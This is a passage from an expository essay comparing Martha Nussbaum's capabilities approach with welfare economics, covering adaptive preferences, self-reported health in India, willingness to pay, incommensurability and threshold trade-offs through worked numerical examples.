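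Animals can't make contracts, and Rawls thought people owe them compassion but not justice. In *Justice for Animals* (2023), Nussbaum argues that every sentient animal is entitled to the chance to live a life characteristic of its species. For an elephant, this includes room to roam and the company of other elephants, so keeping one alone in a zoo is unjust even if it is well fed and free from pain. She rejects the idea that animals deserve more protection the more they resemble humans. Conflicts between animals are the hardest cases, since a lion lives in its characteristic way by killing gazelles.

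### Part by part against welfare economics

Nussbaum departs from welfare economics at each step of assessing a policy. Welfare economists decide what counts as good for each person, compare people with one another if they think such comparisons are possible, and combine the results into an overall judgment.

Economists often measure how much something benefits a person by how much that person would pay for it. Nussbaum notes that some motorcyclists would pay a lot for the right to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. By that measure, a law requiring helmets could do more harm than one that takes away the right to vote. She thinks voting is a basic entitlement and riding without a helmet is not, regardless of what people would pay for either.

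If everyone in Ruth's town would rather have £310 than a polling station, but closing it would leave some of them unable to vote, Nussbaum has to call the closure unjust. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem applies to her theory because she is willing to override a unanimous preference, though only to protect the capabilities on her list. She takes no position on whether Ruth spends her money on opera or Omar spends his on fishing.

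Nussbaum checks whether Ruth and Omar each meet the thresholds instead of comparing their satisfaction. She needs to know whether Omar can see a doctor, not how much pleasure he would get from it. This avoids Robbins's difficulty, but someone still has to decide how much medical care is enough, and that is as much an ethical judgment as choosing how much weight to give a pound.

Nussbaum has no equivalent of a social welfare function, because she combines nothing. She does not add Omar's health to his education, or his capabilities to Ruth's. Suppose the town can choose between three budgets:

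| Budget | Ruth's utility | Omar's utility | Total utility | Does everyone reach all ten thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 | 28 | No, Omar can't get medical care |
| B | 14 | 10 | 24 | Yes |
| C | 19 | 10 | 29 | Yes |

An economist who adds utilities ranks C first, A second and B last. One who looks only for Pareto improvements can rank C above B, but can't rank A against either. Nussbaum rejects A because it leaves Omar below her minimum. She does not rank B against C, since both meet it.

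Nussbaum leaves this open deliberately, because she offers a minimum standard of justice, which a society either meets or fails, and not a ranking of all social states. Unlike Sen, she declines even to use capabilities to assess the quality of life in a whole society. A full ranking would require a complete account of what makes life good, and she thinks citizens should be free to disagree about that. Above the thresholds she leaves the choice to ordinary politics, so the town could use the Pareto principle or a cost-benefit analysis to choose C. An economist could accept her minimum as a constraint and use the usual methods to choose among the options that satisfy it. But a government that can't yet afford any budget that satisfies it would learn only that all its options are unjust, and would need some other way to decide which is worst.

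Nussbaum holds that governments have a duty to secure the ten capabilities. Economists, by contrast, usually describe what a policy would do and leave the decision to others, as Kaldor did when he called compensation a political question. In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she says that a government may leave part of the work to markets or families but remains accountable if people still lack these capabilities. She also cites an American court ruling that a school system could not use a shortage of money to justify excluding disabled children. The court held that the system's inefficiencies must not burden those children more than others.

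Governments therefore have to do more than leave people alone. The US Constitution mostly protects freedoms by limiting what the state may do, as in "Congress shall make no law". The Indian Constitution more often states what citizens have a right to, and an amendment reserves a third of the seats on village councils for women. Nussbaum prefers the Indian model, because a woman who would face violence if she left home to vote isn't really able to vote, even if she has the legal right.

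Nussbaum thinks that rich countries also have a duty to help poor ones reach the thresholds. But she has become more cautious about how they should help, partly because of the economist Angus Deaton's argument that foreign aid often does more harm than good. By 2015 she held that aid must not bypass a country's own democratic decisions, even if doing so would close the gaps faster.

### What Nussbaum thinks economists overlook

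In *Economics still needs philosophy* (2016), Nussbaum argues that economists depend on ideas that philosophers have studied closely but economists now seldom examine. One of these is "welfare". Because the term is normative, an economist who defines it as the satisfaction of preferences takes an ethical position, even if the definition looks like a technical convenience. The article also covers misreadings of Adam Smith, research on happiness, and preferences that people have adapted to poor circumstances.

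Her Kyoto lecture of the same year gives the history behind the complaint. Smith held a chair in philosophy, and John Maynard Keynes and Friedrich Hayek were keenly interested in the subject, but Nussbaum calls the separation between economics and philosophy today "almost total". She says economists need accounts of freedom, desire, emotion and religious difference, but tend to settle such questions too early so that "mathematical sophistication can take its happy course".

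This complaint is too harsh on welfare economics as a whole. Harsanyi thought carefully about which preferences should count, and Kaplow and Shavell defended their view against Kant. Nussbaum makes exceptions for Sen and for the Japanese economists Kotaro Suzumura and Reiko Gotoh. The complaint is fairer when applied to routine cost-benefit analysis, where analysts often count a rich person's pounds the same as a poor person's without defending the choice.

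## Do people's preferences show how well off they are?

Sen and Nussbaum both argue that people who have had little for a long time often stop wanting more. If they are right, a government that aims to satisfy preferences will do the least for these people. A preference that has shrunk or shifted to fit poor options is an *adaptive preference*. The best-known account of such preferences is in the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), which takes its title from the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

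### Elster's fox

Elster asked why anyone should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if those wants depend on what the society offers. In Aesop's fable, the fox decides he doesn't want the grapes because he can't reach them, so by that standard, fencing off the vine would not make him worse off.

Elster objects to how the fox came to think the grapes were sour. The fox never tasted them or decided to care less about them. He lost an uncomfortable wish without noticing. Elster doesn't object to a Stoic who knows she can't have something and trains herself not to want it. She also ends up wanting only what she can get, but she chose to. He doesn't object to preferences that change through learning either. A woman who tries city life and likes it better will still prefer the city if she has to go back to her village.

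Elster proposed a test for preferences that merely follow a person's options. Suppose Omar prefers the village to the city while he can live only in the village, and the city to the village once he can live only in the city. His preferences follow his options, so neither shows where he would be better off. In symbols, let P₁ be a person's strict preferences when the available options are S₁, and P₂ her strict preferences when they are S₂. Her preferences pass the test only if there are no x and y for which x P₁ y and y P₂ x. A strict preference may become indifference, but it may not reverse. Economists can seldom apply the test, because they would have to observe the same person facing both sets of options. The test also doesn't show whether the option a person couldn't have was really worse for her.

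Sen uses adaptation to question whether preferences measure well-being, not to criticise the people who adapt. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), he describes deprived people "cutting desires to shape" to save themselves from disappointment, which he thinks makes good sense for someone who sees no prospect of change. He faults economists who take a lack of complaint for a lack of hardship. It hardly matters to him whether a hungry woman adjusted her desires on purpose or without noticing, because she is just as hungry either way.

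### Widows, widowers and the health of Kerala

Sen's best-known figures come from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out around Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. In *Commodities and Capabilities*, Sen compared the answers of widows and widowers. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, against 2.5% of the widows. For "indifferent" health alone, the figures were 45.6% and zero. So 2.9% of widowers and 2.5% of widows called themselves ill, and nearly the whole gap comes from "indifferent" health, a category with no clear medical standard.

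Widows were among the most neglected people in rural Bengal, and Sen concludes that widows and widowers differed in what they thought worth mentioning. He is probably right, but the figures alone don't prove it. Widowers could remarry and Hindu widows seldom did, so the men who were still widowers may have been older or frailer than the widows. The women's figure of exactly zero may also reflect who was in the room when they answered.

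His second example covers whole populations. *Health: perception versus observation* (Sen 2002) contrasts a patient's "internal" view of her health with a doctor's "external" view. Kerala had the longest life expectancy of any Indian state, about 74 years, and nearly all its young people could read. It also had by far the highest rate of self-reported illness. Bihar, where people died younger and had poor schools and clinics, had one of the lowest rates. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans, disease by disease. Judged by these reports alone, Bihar would be the healthiest of the three and the United States the least healthy.

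Some of Kerala's extra illness is real. More of its people live long enough to develop chronic diseases, and more of them see a doctor who can diagnose their illnesses. But this can hardly explain why Bihar, which has much higher death rates, looks healthy.

In *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* (2009), S. V. Subramanian and colleagues used three national surveys of India, taken between 1995 and 2004, and found that people with no education reported more sickness and worse health than the most educated. If low expectations were the main cause, poor and badly schooled Indians should have reported less illness than others. Yet according to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* (2023), richer Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although the poor die sooner. The pattern seems to depend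 on the survey and on how researchers adjust for age and other differences.

Researchers can also check by asking people to rate the health of an imaginary person, such as a man who gets out of breath on the stairs. If Omar calls that man healthy and Ruth calls him ill, they have different standards, and a researcher can adjust their ratings of their own health to allow for this. Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues did this for India, China and Indonesia in *Does Reporting Heterogeneity Bias the Measurement of Health Disparities?* (2008). They found that standards differed between social groups, but not by enough to distort the measured inequalities much. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, compared old people's ratings of their health with more objective signs of disability and illness. Women's standards varied between regions, which fits the contrast between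 Kerala and Bihar. But within a region, men and women seemed to use much the same standards, which fits Sen's account of the widows less well.

Blood pressure can be measured, so it provides a more objective check on what people say about their health. In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) compared self-reports with diagnostic tests on the same people and found that the self-reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease. But high blood pressure often has no symptoms, so people may fail to report it because they need a test, not because they have resigned themselves to poor health.

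Self-reports do better at predicting death. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* cites a 1997 review by Ellen Idler and Yael Benyamini, who found that in the great majority of studies, people's ratings of their own health improved predictions of who would die. A health ministry can therefore learn a good deal by asking people in one district about their health, but it would be unwise to use self-reports to divide its budget between Kerala and Bihar.

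### How low expectations make people worse off

Some anthropologists have reported that a rural Indian woman asked about her own welfare will answer about her family's, and have concluded that the idea of personal welfare doesn't apply in such societies. Sen replies that when women don't think of their own interests separately from their family's, this helps keep households unequal, and that being underfed is bad for a woman whatever she thinks about it.

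He uses bargaining theory to explain the mechanism. A couple gain by living together, but they have to divide what they gain. Suppose Ruth and her husband have 100 units of food and care to share, and each would have 20 if they separated. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximizes the product of what each gains over separating. Here that is 50 each, since 30 × 30 = 900 and any other split gives less. If Ruth would have nothing after a separation and her husband would still have 20, the formula gives her only 40.

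Now suppose that Ruth would again have 20 on her own, but that while they are together she counts half of what her husband gets as a benefit to herself. If she gets 10 units and he gets 90, she sees herself as having 10 + 45 = 55, a gain of 35, while he gains 70. The formula selects this division because the product of their gains, 2,450, is the highest possible. Ruth is content with 10 units, half of what she would have alone. Sen doesn't rely on Nash's formula and claims only that the less weight someone gives to her own well-being, the worse her share is likely to be.

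Deaths are evidence of how well off people are that does not depend on their opinions of their own lives. In the 1980s there were 87 or 88 females for every 100 males in the northern states of Haryana and Punjab, and 103 in Kerala. If India had had Africa's average ratio, it would have had about 30 million more women. Sen points out that women in the north earned less outside the home, which left them with less to fall back on and made their work seem less valuable. Northern and southern India also differ in marriage customs and in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of earnings.

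### Vasanti and Jayamma

Nussbaum's evidence comes mostly from the cases of particular women. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were wrong, but that women had to put up with such things. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for less money than the men earned. Men could go on to learn brick moulding, which paid better, while women carried bricks for as long as they worked there. Jayamma did not protest, because she thought this was simply how things were. Women in a dry district of Andhra Pradesh were badly nourished and had no reliable clean water, yet they showed no anger about it until they learned from a government programme what they could ask for. They then demanded water, electricity and a health visitor. They were less satisfied than before, although their prospects had improved.

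In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum argues that anyone who defends universal norms has to treat some of the things people want as more important than others. She also holds that some existing preferences are bad grounds for policy. Elster's account of adaptive preferences is too narrow for her purpose because it covers only desires that people had and then gave up, as the fox did with the grapes. A woman who has never met a female brick moulder may never have wanted to be one.

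His account would also be too broad if it condemned every preference that fits what is possible. Most children who want to fly like birds, or to be the best opera singer in the world, outgrow these wishes, and nobody thinks a government should revive them. So knowing how a preference formed is not enough to decide whether to set it aside. Nussbaum thinks we also need to know whether the person has given up something she is entitled to, and her list of ten capabilities is meant to identify those entitlements.

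This makes her position clearer, but she loses an argument for the list. If she uses the list to identify which preferences are bad, their badness can't also be a reason to accept it. The title of Rosa Terlazzo's paper *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (2014) refers to this worry. In philosophy, perfectionism is the view that politics may rest on an ideal of the good life. Nussbaum replies that informed desire still gives the list some support, because women who have gained these capabilities, such as Vasanti, do not want to lose them.

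Nussbaum admits that she is opposing many women's preferences about their own lives as well as men's preferences about women. She answers the charge of paternalism by saying that she would give Jayamma the chance to mould bricks, which Jayamma could turn down.

### Making the best of bad options

The philosopher Harriet Baber thinks that Nussbaum's examples do not show deformed preferences. Jayamma chose carrying bricks over earning nothing, which doesn't show that she preferred carrying to moulding. If she ranked moulding first, carrying second and no work third, then she got her second choice because someone had ruled out the first, and an economist who cares only about preferences can say that this made her worse off. On the same reasoning, the women in Andhra Pradesh were rational but lacked information, which the programme supplied. Harsanyi's informed preferences would give the right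 answer here without a list of capabilities.

Baber adds that some people really acquire a taste for conditions that others consider bad, and that they are usually better off with that taste satisfied than frustrated. In *Nussbaum: A Utilitarian Critique* (2009), the legal scholar Mark Stein also rejects the claim that it is wrong to give weight to adaptive preferences. He thinks most of Nussbaum's capabilities are elements of welfare for most or all people, so he expects utilitarianism and her approach to agree much of the time.

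Nussbaum objects, following Sen, that counting adaptive preferences biases policy towards the status quo. Utilitarians can reply that they count future as well as present satisfaction. Suppose Jayamma rates her life at 6 out of 10, and promotion would bring a difficult first year at 5 and then ten years at 8. Her ratings over the eleven years would add up to 85, compared with 66 if nothing changed, so utilitarians would promote her even though she is content now. But if she would soon get used to moulding and rate her life at 6 again, utilitarians would see no gain beyond whatever the extra money does for others. Nussbaum would still think the kiln had treated her unjustly, and no fact about Jayamma's feelings would settle that disagreement.

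In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader tries to keep the concept of adaptive preferences while respecting the people it describes. She defines a preference as adaptive in the troubling sense if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change if the person thought it over in better conditions. The third condition is a prediction and may be false.

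Khader objects to treating deprived people as though they cannot think for themselves. A wife who eats last may value food as much as anyone does, but be trading it for the goodwill of her mother-in-law, on which her safety depends. Lecturing her about nutrition would be useless and insulting, whereas having her own income might let her refuse the trade. Khader still needs an account of basic flourishing, which she hopes people from different cultures can work out together. Khader's definition of adaptive preferences is better than Elster's for aid workers, because applying it involves asking what a woman would lose by changing her behaviour.

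Disabled people have particular reason to distrust the concept of adaptive preferences. Elizabeth Barnes argued in 2009 that when a disabled person says her life is good and philosophers attribute this to adaptation, they have assumed that disability is bad for her before hearing the evidence. Sen's example of a cheerful man who cannot walk comes close to inviting this mistake, but avoids it because the man would also like to be able to get about.

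### Contentment and choice

Doubting someone's report of her satisfaction is different from doubting her preferences between real options, and most of Sen's evidence supports only the first. The Singur survey, for example, recorded how widows described their health but did not test whether they would refuse treatment if offered it.

Studies of life satisfaction give the first doubt mixed support. In 1978, Philip Brickman and colleagues asked 29 people paralysed in accidents how happy they were, on a scale from 0 to 5. They averaged 2.96, against 3.82 for a comparison group. The study doesn't prove that paralysis makes no lasting difference, though people often cite it as if it did. Later studies tracked individuals for years. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found in *Does Happiness Adapt?* (2008) that disabled people in Britain recovered between 30% and 50% of the satisfaction they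 had lost. Richard Lucas (2007) found little recovery in British and German data.

Poverty seems to be even harder to get used to. In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2016), Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi used records on almost 54,000 people in Germany from 1985 to 2012 and found that satisfaction fell when people became poor and stayed low for as long as they remained poor. This is evidence against the idea that poor people are generally resigned to their condition. It does not cover Sen's central cases, however, because people who become poor in Germany remember something better, and a Bengali widow or a kiln worker may not.

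People get used to improvements. In *The Half-Life of Happiness* (2018), Sebastian Galiani, Paul Gertler and Raimundo Undurraga studied an experiment in which a charity gave better houses to very poor families in Latin America. The families' satisfaction rose substantially, but about eight months later 60% of the gain had disappeared. A government that relied only on satisfaction scores might conclude that better housing is hardly worth paying for. Gains may fade less quickly when people are asked what they feel able to do. In *Beyond the grumpy rich man and the happy peasant*, White explores a measure of this kind in rural India. She calls it "inner wellbeing" and considers it close to Sen's approach.

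Kidney patients show that people's satisfaction can be a poor guide to their preferences. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) prompted dialysis patients and healthy people to record their mood at intervals during the day, and found no evidence that the patients were less happy. Yet George Loewenstein and Peter Ubel pointed out in 2008 that patients who report being about as happy as healthy people often say they would give up part of their remaining lives to be well again. Their feelings had adapted but their preferences had not, so an economist would have learned that they had lost something important by asking what they would choose, but not by asking how happy they were.

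There is less evidence on whether people pass up good options because they have learned not to want them. The economist Robert Jensen (2012) sent recruiters for telephone and office jobs to randomly chosen villages in northern India, where hardly anyone had heard of such work. Over three years, women there aged 15 to 21 were five to six percentage points less likely to marry or have a child than women in other villages, and more likely to take jobs or continue their education. This supports Baber, since the women took a better option once they had one. But they also said they wanted fewer children and more years of paid work than the other women, so their earlier wishes had partly adapted to their old prospects, as Sen would expect. A survey of women's wishes before the recruiters came would have been a poor guide to which jobs or schools to provide.

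This matters most when welfare economists infer people's welfare from choices among very few options. Jayamma's wage shows only that she preferred the kiln to whatever else she could find. It doesn't show how much she would have valued the promotion that nobody offered her.

The residents of Ruth's town would give up their polling station for £310 each. If they have voted for years, know what the council does and could easily have kept the station, the evidence on adaptation gives an economist no grounds to discount their choice. Nussbaum could not then say that the residents had misjudged their own good, so her objection to the closure would have to rest on what she thinks citizens are owed.

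## Can gains in one capability make up for losses in another?

An economist who reports that the residents of Ruth's town would give up their polling station for £310 has measured the chance to vote in pounds. Nussbaum objects to this step even if the residents know exactly what they want. She holds in *Creating Capabilities* that the central capabilities differ in quality, not just quantity, and that putting them on a single numerical scale distorts them. Philosophers call goods *commensurable* if they can all be measured on one scale of value. Economists have a practical reason to want such a scale, because their method requires them to subtract losses from gains.

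### Why cost-benefit analysis needs a common scale

Suppose a council can spend £1 million on either a safer road junction or a library. Sen (2000) explains in *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis* that analysts treat a cost as a forgone benefit, so the cost of the junction is the benefit the library would have provided. To subtract the value of the books from the value of the lives saved, the council has to express both in the same unit. If the junction would prevent one death, which the council values at £2 million based on residents' own choices about risk, and readers would pay £1.2 million for the library, the junction's net benefit is £800,000.

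US government agencies use a figure of this kind, the value of a statistical life. Sunstein (2013), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, finds it easiest to defend when the people a rule protects also pay for the protection. Suppose a rule adds £300 to the price of a car and cuts each buyer's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. If buyers would pay only £200 for that reduction, the rule makes them worse off by their own estimate. When buyers pay for their own protection, the scale reflects only how each person weighs her own safety against her own money. The figure is harder to defend when Ruth pays for a rule that makes Omar safer.

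In "Flawed Foundations" (1997), Nussbaum criticises law and economics, the school of legal scholars who assess laws with the tools of economists. She argues that the school is deeply committed to treating all of a person's ends as commensurable, or measurable on a single scale, and that it has ignored objections philosophers have known since the fourth century BC. Plato had proposed a science of measurement that would turn hard ethical choices into sums. Aristotle answered that honour, wisdom and pleasure are good in different ways, so their goodness cannot be measured as amounts of one thing.

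Economists can fairly reply that they don't treat everything people value as amounts of a single good either. Since the 1930s most have used utility numbers only to record a person's ranking, and someone can rank a visit to his father above a film without thinking that the visit provides more of the same good. But cost-benefit analysis also assumes that for every loss, some sum of money would leave the person exactly as well off as before. That is plausible for a parking space and much less plausible for the freedom to practise a religion, so Aristotle's point is a stronger objection to this assumption than to the use of utility numbers.

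### Helmets and votes

Nussbaum contrasts helmet laws with the loss of the vote. Suppose 100 motorcyclists would each pay £200 to ride without a helmet, and 1,000 residents would each pay £5 to keep the vote. Measured by willingness to pay, a law requiring helmets does £20,000 of harm and a law abolishing elections does £5,000. Nussbaum says some people might even want to be paid to vote, but she calls the loss of the vote "a cost of a distinctive kind", one that no citizen should have to bear.

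People may put a low price on a vote partly because one ballot almost never decides an election. A resident might pay £5 to keep her own vote and far more to go on living in a democracy. Sen makes a similar point about the environment. How much he would give to save a coastline depends on what others will do, while how much he would pay for toothpaste doesn't depend on what others pay for theirs. Surveys that ignore this produce odd answers. He cites one in which people would pay about as much on average to save 2,000 migratory birds as to save 200,000.

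Better surveys might therefore raise the figure for the vote. Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argue that people lose welfare when someone compromises their moral values, that willingness to pay is the best measure of this loss, and that government agencies should count it. But they also accept that the law puts some moral commitments beyond cost-benefit analysis, and that sparing people this loss is not the main reason for protecting moral values. That brings them close to Nussbaum. If the most careful survey still found that the residents would pay only £5 each, she would not abolish the elections. Her example is good evidence that willingness to pay does not measure what justice requires, but it gives no reason to avoid the measure for helmets, where she thinks justice is not at stake.

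### The obvious question and the tragic question

Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, distinguishes two questions about a choice. The "obvious question" is what to do, and the "tragic question" is whether any of the options is free of serious moral wrongdoing. She accepts that cost-benefit analysis helps with the obvious question. But it does not help people ask or answer the tragic question, and it can make them think that the obvious question is the only one.

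In Sophocles' *Antigone*, the ruler Creon forbids anyone to bury Antigone's brother, a traitor, but her religion requires her to bury him. Whichever she obeys, she does something seriously wrong by standards she has reason to respect, and knowing which wrong is smaller would not change that. Following the philosopher Hegel, Nussbaum thinks the play should lead its audience to imagine a city where nobody faces this choice. Many modern states have moved towards this, for example by excusing pacifists from fighting.

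Nussbaum's favourite modern case is the choice poor Indian parents face between sending a child to school and sending him to work for wages the family needs. Suppose the wages are worth 10 to the family and schooling is worth 8. An analysis that only compares these values concludes that the family is right to send him to work, even though he can't read. Someone who asks the tragic question will also ask why the family has only these two options. Kerala offered flexible school hours and a free midday meal that was worth more to families than the lost wages. In 2001 the Indian Supreme Court ordered every state to serve cooked meals in its primary schools.

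A good cost-benefit analyst could also have thought of the meal, and might well have found that its benefits exceeded its cost. But her method only compares the options already listed, whereas the tragic question prompts a search for others. In a comment to a US government review of regulation, Nussbaum argues that officials need to acknowledge openly that people are losing something they ought to have, because otherwise officials will have too little incentive to prevent such conflicts in future. This is plausible, but she supports it only with examples, and nobody has compared governments that ask the question with governments that don't.

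The tragic question also affects what to do now. In a passage Stein quotes from the article, Nussbaum says there is an "extremely strong case" for ruling out options that violate a fundamental entitlement when other options do not.

### One budget and four rules

A council has £200,000, enough for either evening classes or a clinic. It scores the health and education of the three people affected from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 5 for each capability. Without either project, Ruth scores 8 for health and 6 for education, Omar scores 6 and 5, and Nadia, who has an untreated illness, scores 3 and 5. The classes would raise everyone's education by 2. The clinic would raise Nadia's health by 2 and the others' by 1.

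Suppose Ruth and Omar each care twice as much about education as about health, so each one's utility is health plus twice education. Nadia cares twice as much about health as about education. Suppose also that the council can compare their utilities.

| | Classes: health, education | Utility | Clinic: health, education | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 8, 8 | 24 | 9, 6 | 21 |
| Omar | 6, 7 | 20 | 7, 5 | 17 |
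| Nadia | 3, 7 | 13 | 5, 5 | 15 |
| Total | 17, 22 | 57 | 21, 16 | 53 |

*Summed utility* favours the classes, by 57 to 53.

The *Pareto principle* ranks both projects above doing nothing, since each makes all three people better off. It does not rank one project against the other, because Ruth and Omar prefer the classes and Nadia prefers the clinic.

A *weighted index* multiplies the scores for health and education by weights and adds the results, as published indices do. With equal weights, the classes score 39 and the clinic 37. If health counts double, the clinic scores 58 and the classes 56. The clinic ranks higher once a point of health is worth more than one and a half points of education.

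*Nussbaum's thresholds* favour the clinic, because it brings everyone up to at least 5 in both capabilities, while the classes leave Nadia's health below 5. The council can see this without adding anything up, since it only needs to know whether each person's health and education are each good enough.

Nadia's row most clearly illustrates Nussbaum's view that one capability can't make up for another. With equal weights, she scores a total of 10 with either project, because two extra points of education offset the loss of two points of health. Nussbaum thinks that an educated woman with an untreated illness still lacks something she is owed.

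If Nadia came to love learning as much as the others do, her utility would be 17 with the classes and 15 with the clinic. All three would then prefer the classes, so the Pareto principle would favour them. Nussbaum would still choose the clinic, which is the kind of conflict that Kaplow and Shavell's theorem predicts. Stein, though a utilitarian, does not think this possibility damages Nussbaum's theory much. He doubts, for instance, that people in rich countries would be better off if the government replaced health cover with cash.

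### When not everyone can reach every threshold

In the example, the council could afford to bring everyone up to the thresholds. Stein points out that no country can do this, because Nussbaum's first capability is to live a life of normal length, and some people will die young whatever anyone spends on them. Nussbaum writes that a nation may be unable to secure all the capabilities "in desperate circumstances", but on Stein's account even the richest countries can't secure them all.

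Often a government could still do a little more for such people. The economist Kenneth Arrow warned in 1973 that there could be medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a price that would impoverish everyone else. Stein calls claims to this kind of help *insatiable entitlements*. He reads Nussbaum as giving anyone below a threshold absolute priority over everyone above it, so that a government would have to fund another doctor or research project as long as it helped those below at all. The philosopher Peter Singer objected in 2002 that a society with one member below the minimum would have to spend everything on that person first.

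This also affects taxes. Under Rawls's difference principle, redistribution goes no further than equal incomes. Stein thinks that on Nussbaum's principles, a government should keep raising taxes on whatever people don't need to stay at the thresholds, until higher taxes would bring in less money.

Nussbaum sometimes says that a government owes people only the "social basis" of health, since it can't guarantee health itself. Stein replies that money is part of the social basis, so the demand still has no limit. Nussbaum could define the threshold as a standard of medical care that gives most people a normal lifespan. That is probably the most sensible repair, but Stein objects that it would turn her theory into one about resources. This would be a real concession, since she and Sen moved away from resources because the same resources do less for some people than for others.

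Another problem is how to choose between people who are all below a threshold when the budget is limited. In an example adapted from Stein's, a normal life lasts 80 years and a health service can afford only one of three treatments.

- One patient will die at 40. Treatment would let her live to 60, a gain of 20 years.
- Another will die at 30. Treatment would let him live to 35, a gain of 5 years.
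- Two others will die at 78. Treatment would let both of them live to 80, a gain of 4 years in all.

Treating the first patient produces the largest gain, treating the man who would die at 30 puts the worst-off first, and treating the last two brings the most people to the threshold. Nussbaum's theory does not determine which choice is right. All the gains are in the same capability and the same unit, so her view that capabilities differ in kind can't explain why she has no answer.

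Nussbaum reports that when she presents her approach to economists and policy makers, they usually begin by asking how to make trade-offs. In *Frontiers of Justice*, she answers that if a nation cannot secure every capability for everyone, justice has not been fully done, and what to do next is "a purely practical question". Stein finds this odd coming from a critic of Rawls, because Rawls had used similar words to postpone the question of care for people with expensive medical needs. Stein asks whether deciding who gets a scarce organ isn't a matter of justice. It surely is, since a patient denied the organ because of her race would have a complaint of justice against the hospital, even though the hospital could not have saved everyone.

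### Does Nussbaum rely on utilitarianism?

Stein also thinks Nussbaum relies on a principle she doesn't acknowledge. Nussbaum praises the private school that her nephew Arthur, who has Asperger syndrome, attended at the state's expense, and where he made friends and learned quickly. The state could have spent the same money on a tiny chance of prolonging the life of someone with a terminal illness. That person is also below a threshold, so Stein concludes that Nussbaum must be preferring the project that does more good.

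Nussbaum recommends that poor countries provide primary education for all children, but she does not recommend costly individual help for disabled children, even though severely disabled children there are also below the thresholds. Stein concludes that she must think the money would do more good in other ways. He thinks that if a school can pay for either a personal assistant for one child or a teacher for thirty children who have no teacher, it should hire the teacher, and that Nussbaum agrees.

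Stein is right that Nussbaum needs some principle about how much good a policy does, but wrong to treat every such principle as borrowed from utilitarianism. A person can care about the size of a gain in health or learning without measuring it by pleasure or desire. The thirty children may also have a strong claim because they have no teacher, and someone who gives extra weight to people who are further behind could hire the teacher for that reason. Stein says he would much rather maximise capabilities than bring everyone up to a minimum level of welfare, so he cares more about how Nussbaum distributes benefits than about what she measures.

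Nussbaum would give more importance to the broad items on her list than to the details under them. If Sesha cannot choose between candidates, for example, her community should look for other ways to include her in political life. Nussbaum also advises officials to define their goals so that they can be met together. A council may be able to provide both a clinic and "access to nature" if it defines access as a park within walking distance, but may not if it defines access as a garden for every household. Careful definitions prevent some conflicts, but they don't help a hospital decide which of two patients should get its only organ.

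### Measures that improve several capabilities at once

Nussbaum's most useful advice is to start with whatever improves several capabilities at once, as Vasanti's loan did. De-Shalit and Wolff (2013), replying to her in *On Fertile Functionings*, want governments to prioritize building such *fertile functionings* and preventing *corrosive disadvantages*, such as drug addiction, homelessness and perhaps uncontrollable debt.

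Suppose Omar is in debt, and the council can pay for either debt advice or a gym pass. The advice would let him keep his flat, sleep better and see his friends again, while the pass would improve only his health, and by no more than the better sleep would. The council can choose the advice without weighing health against friendship, because the advice is at least as good for every capability.

The same reasoning does not settle the choice between debt advice for Omar and a bus that would take Nadia to college, where she would gain skills, friends and a better job. This is because both are fertile and help different people in different ways. Someone also has to find out which functionings are fertile. De-Shalit and Wolff say they only speculated about the value of a supportive network of friends, though they see growing support for the value of self-control.

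A government that always favoured fertile measures might also neglect people like Sesha, whose gains seldom lead to others. Her mother, Eva Kittay, describes an early training programme in which Sesha made wonderful progress for five months and then less and less. Nussbaum criticised Rawls for treating care as important only when it helps a citizen cooperate again. She would have to keep fertility from becoming a similar test, perhaps by using it only to choose between ways of helping the same person.

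### Differing in kind and being impossible to rank

People often confuse incommensurability with incomparability. Goods are *incommensurable* if no single scale measures them all, and *incomparable* if nobody can rank them. Nussbaum accepts that goods are incommensurable but denies that this makes them incomparable. A council should clearly save a child's life before repainting the library, even though no common unit measures the value of both.

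In *Incommensurability, Welfare Economics, and the Law*, the law professor Richard Craswell argues against scholars who think that incommensurable values undermine the economic case for particular legal decisions. He says that many criticisms of economic arguments have little to do with incommensurability. This is true of some objections to cost-benefit analysis. If a council counts Omar's £200 for a clinic as less than Ruth's £1,000 although he is far poorer, the mistake is in the weights, and the council could correct it and still measure everything in pounds.

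Stein thinks Nussbaum misunderstands her own theory on this point. Nussbaum writes that people should not give up emotional health to gain a great deal of employment opportunity, because capabilities are not interchangeable. Stein argues that the theory forbids this exchange only if it would push someone below a threshold. If some people have more than enough emotional health, the theory requires them to give some up so that others can have enough work. It applies the same rule within a single capability, so thresholds, not differences in kind, decide which exchanges are acceptable.

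Stein goes on to say that the thresholds create a single scale after all, on which anything below a threshold is worth infinitely more than anything above it. Here he confuses ranking things with measuring them on a common scale. A nurse who always treats heavy bleeding before sprained ankles ranks the injuries but doesn't measure them in the same unit. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that some strict rankings of this type can't be represented by giving each option a single number. If a person always prefers more of one good and looks at a second good only to break ties, and both can vary by any amount, no set of utility numbers fits her ranking. Nussbaum can therefore put the thresholds first and still consistently deny that there is a common scale.

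### Sen's explicit weights

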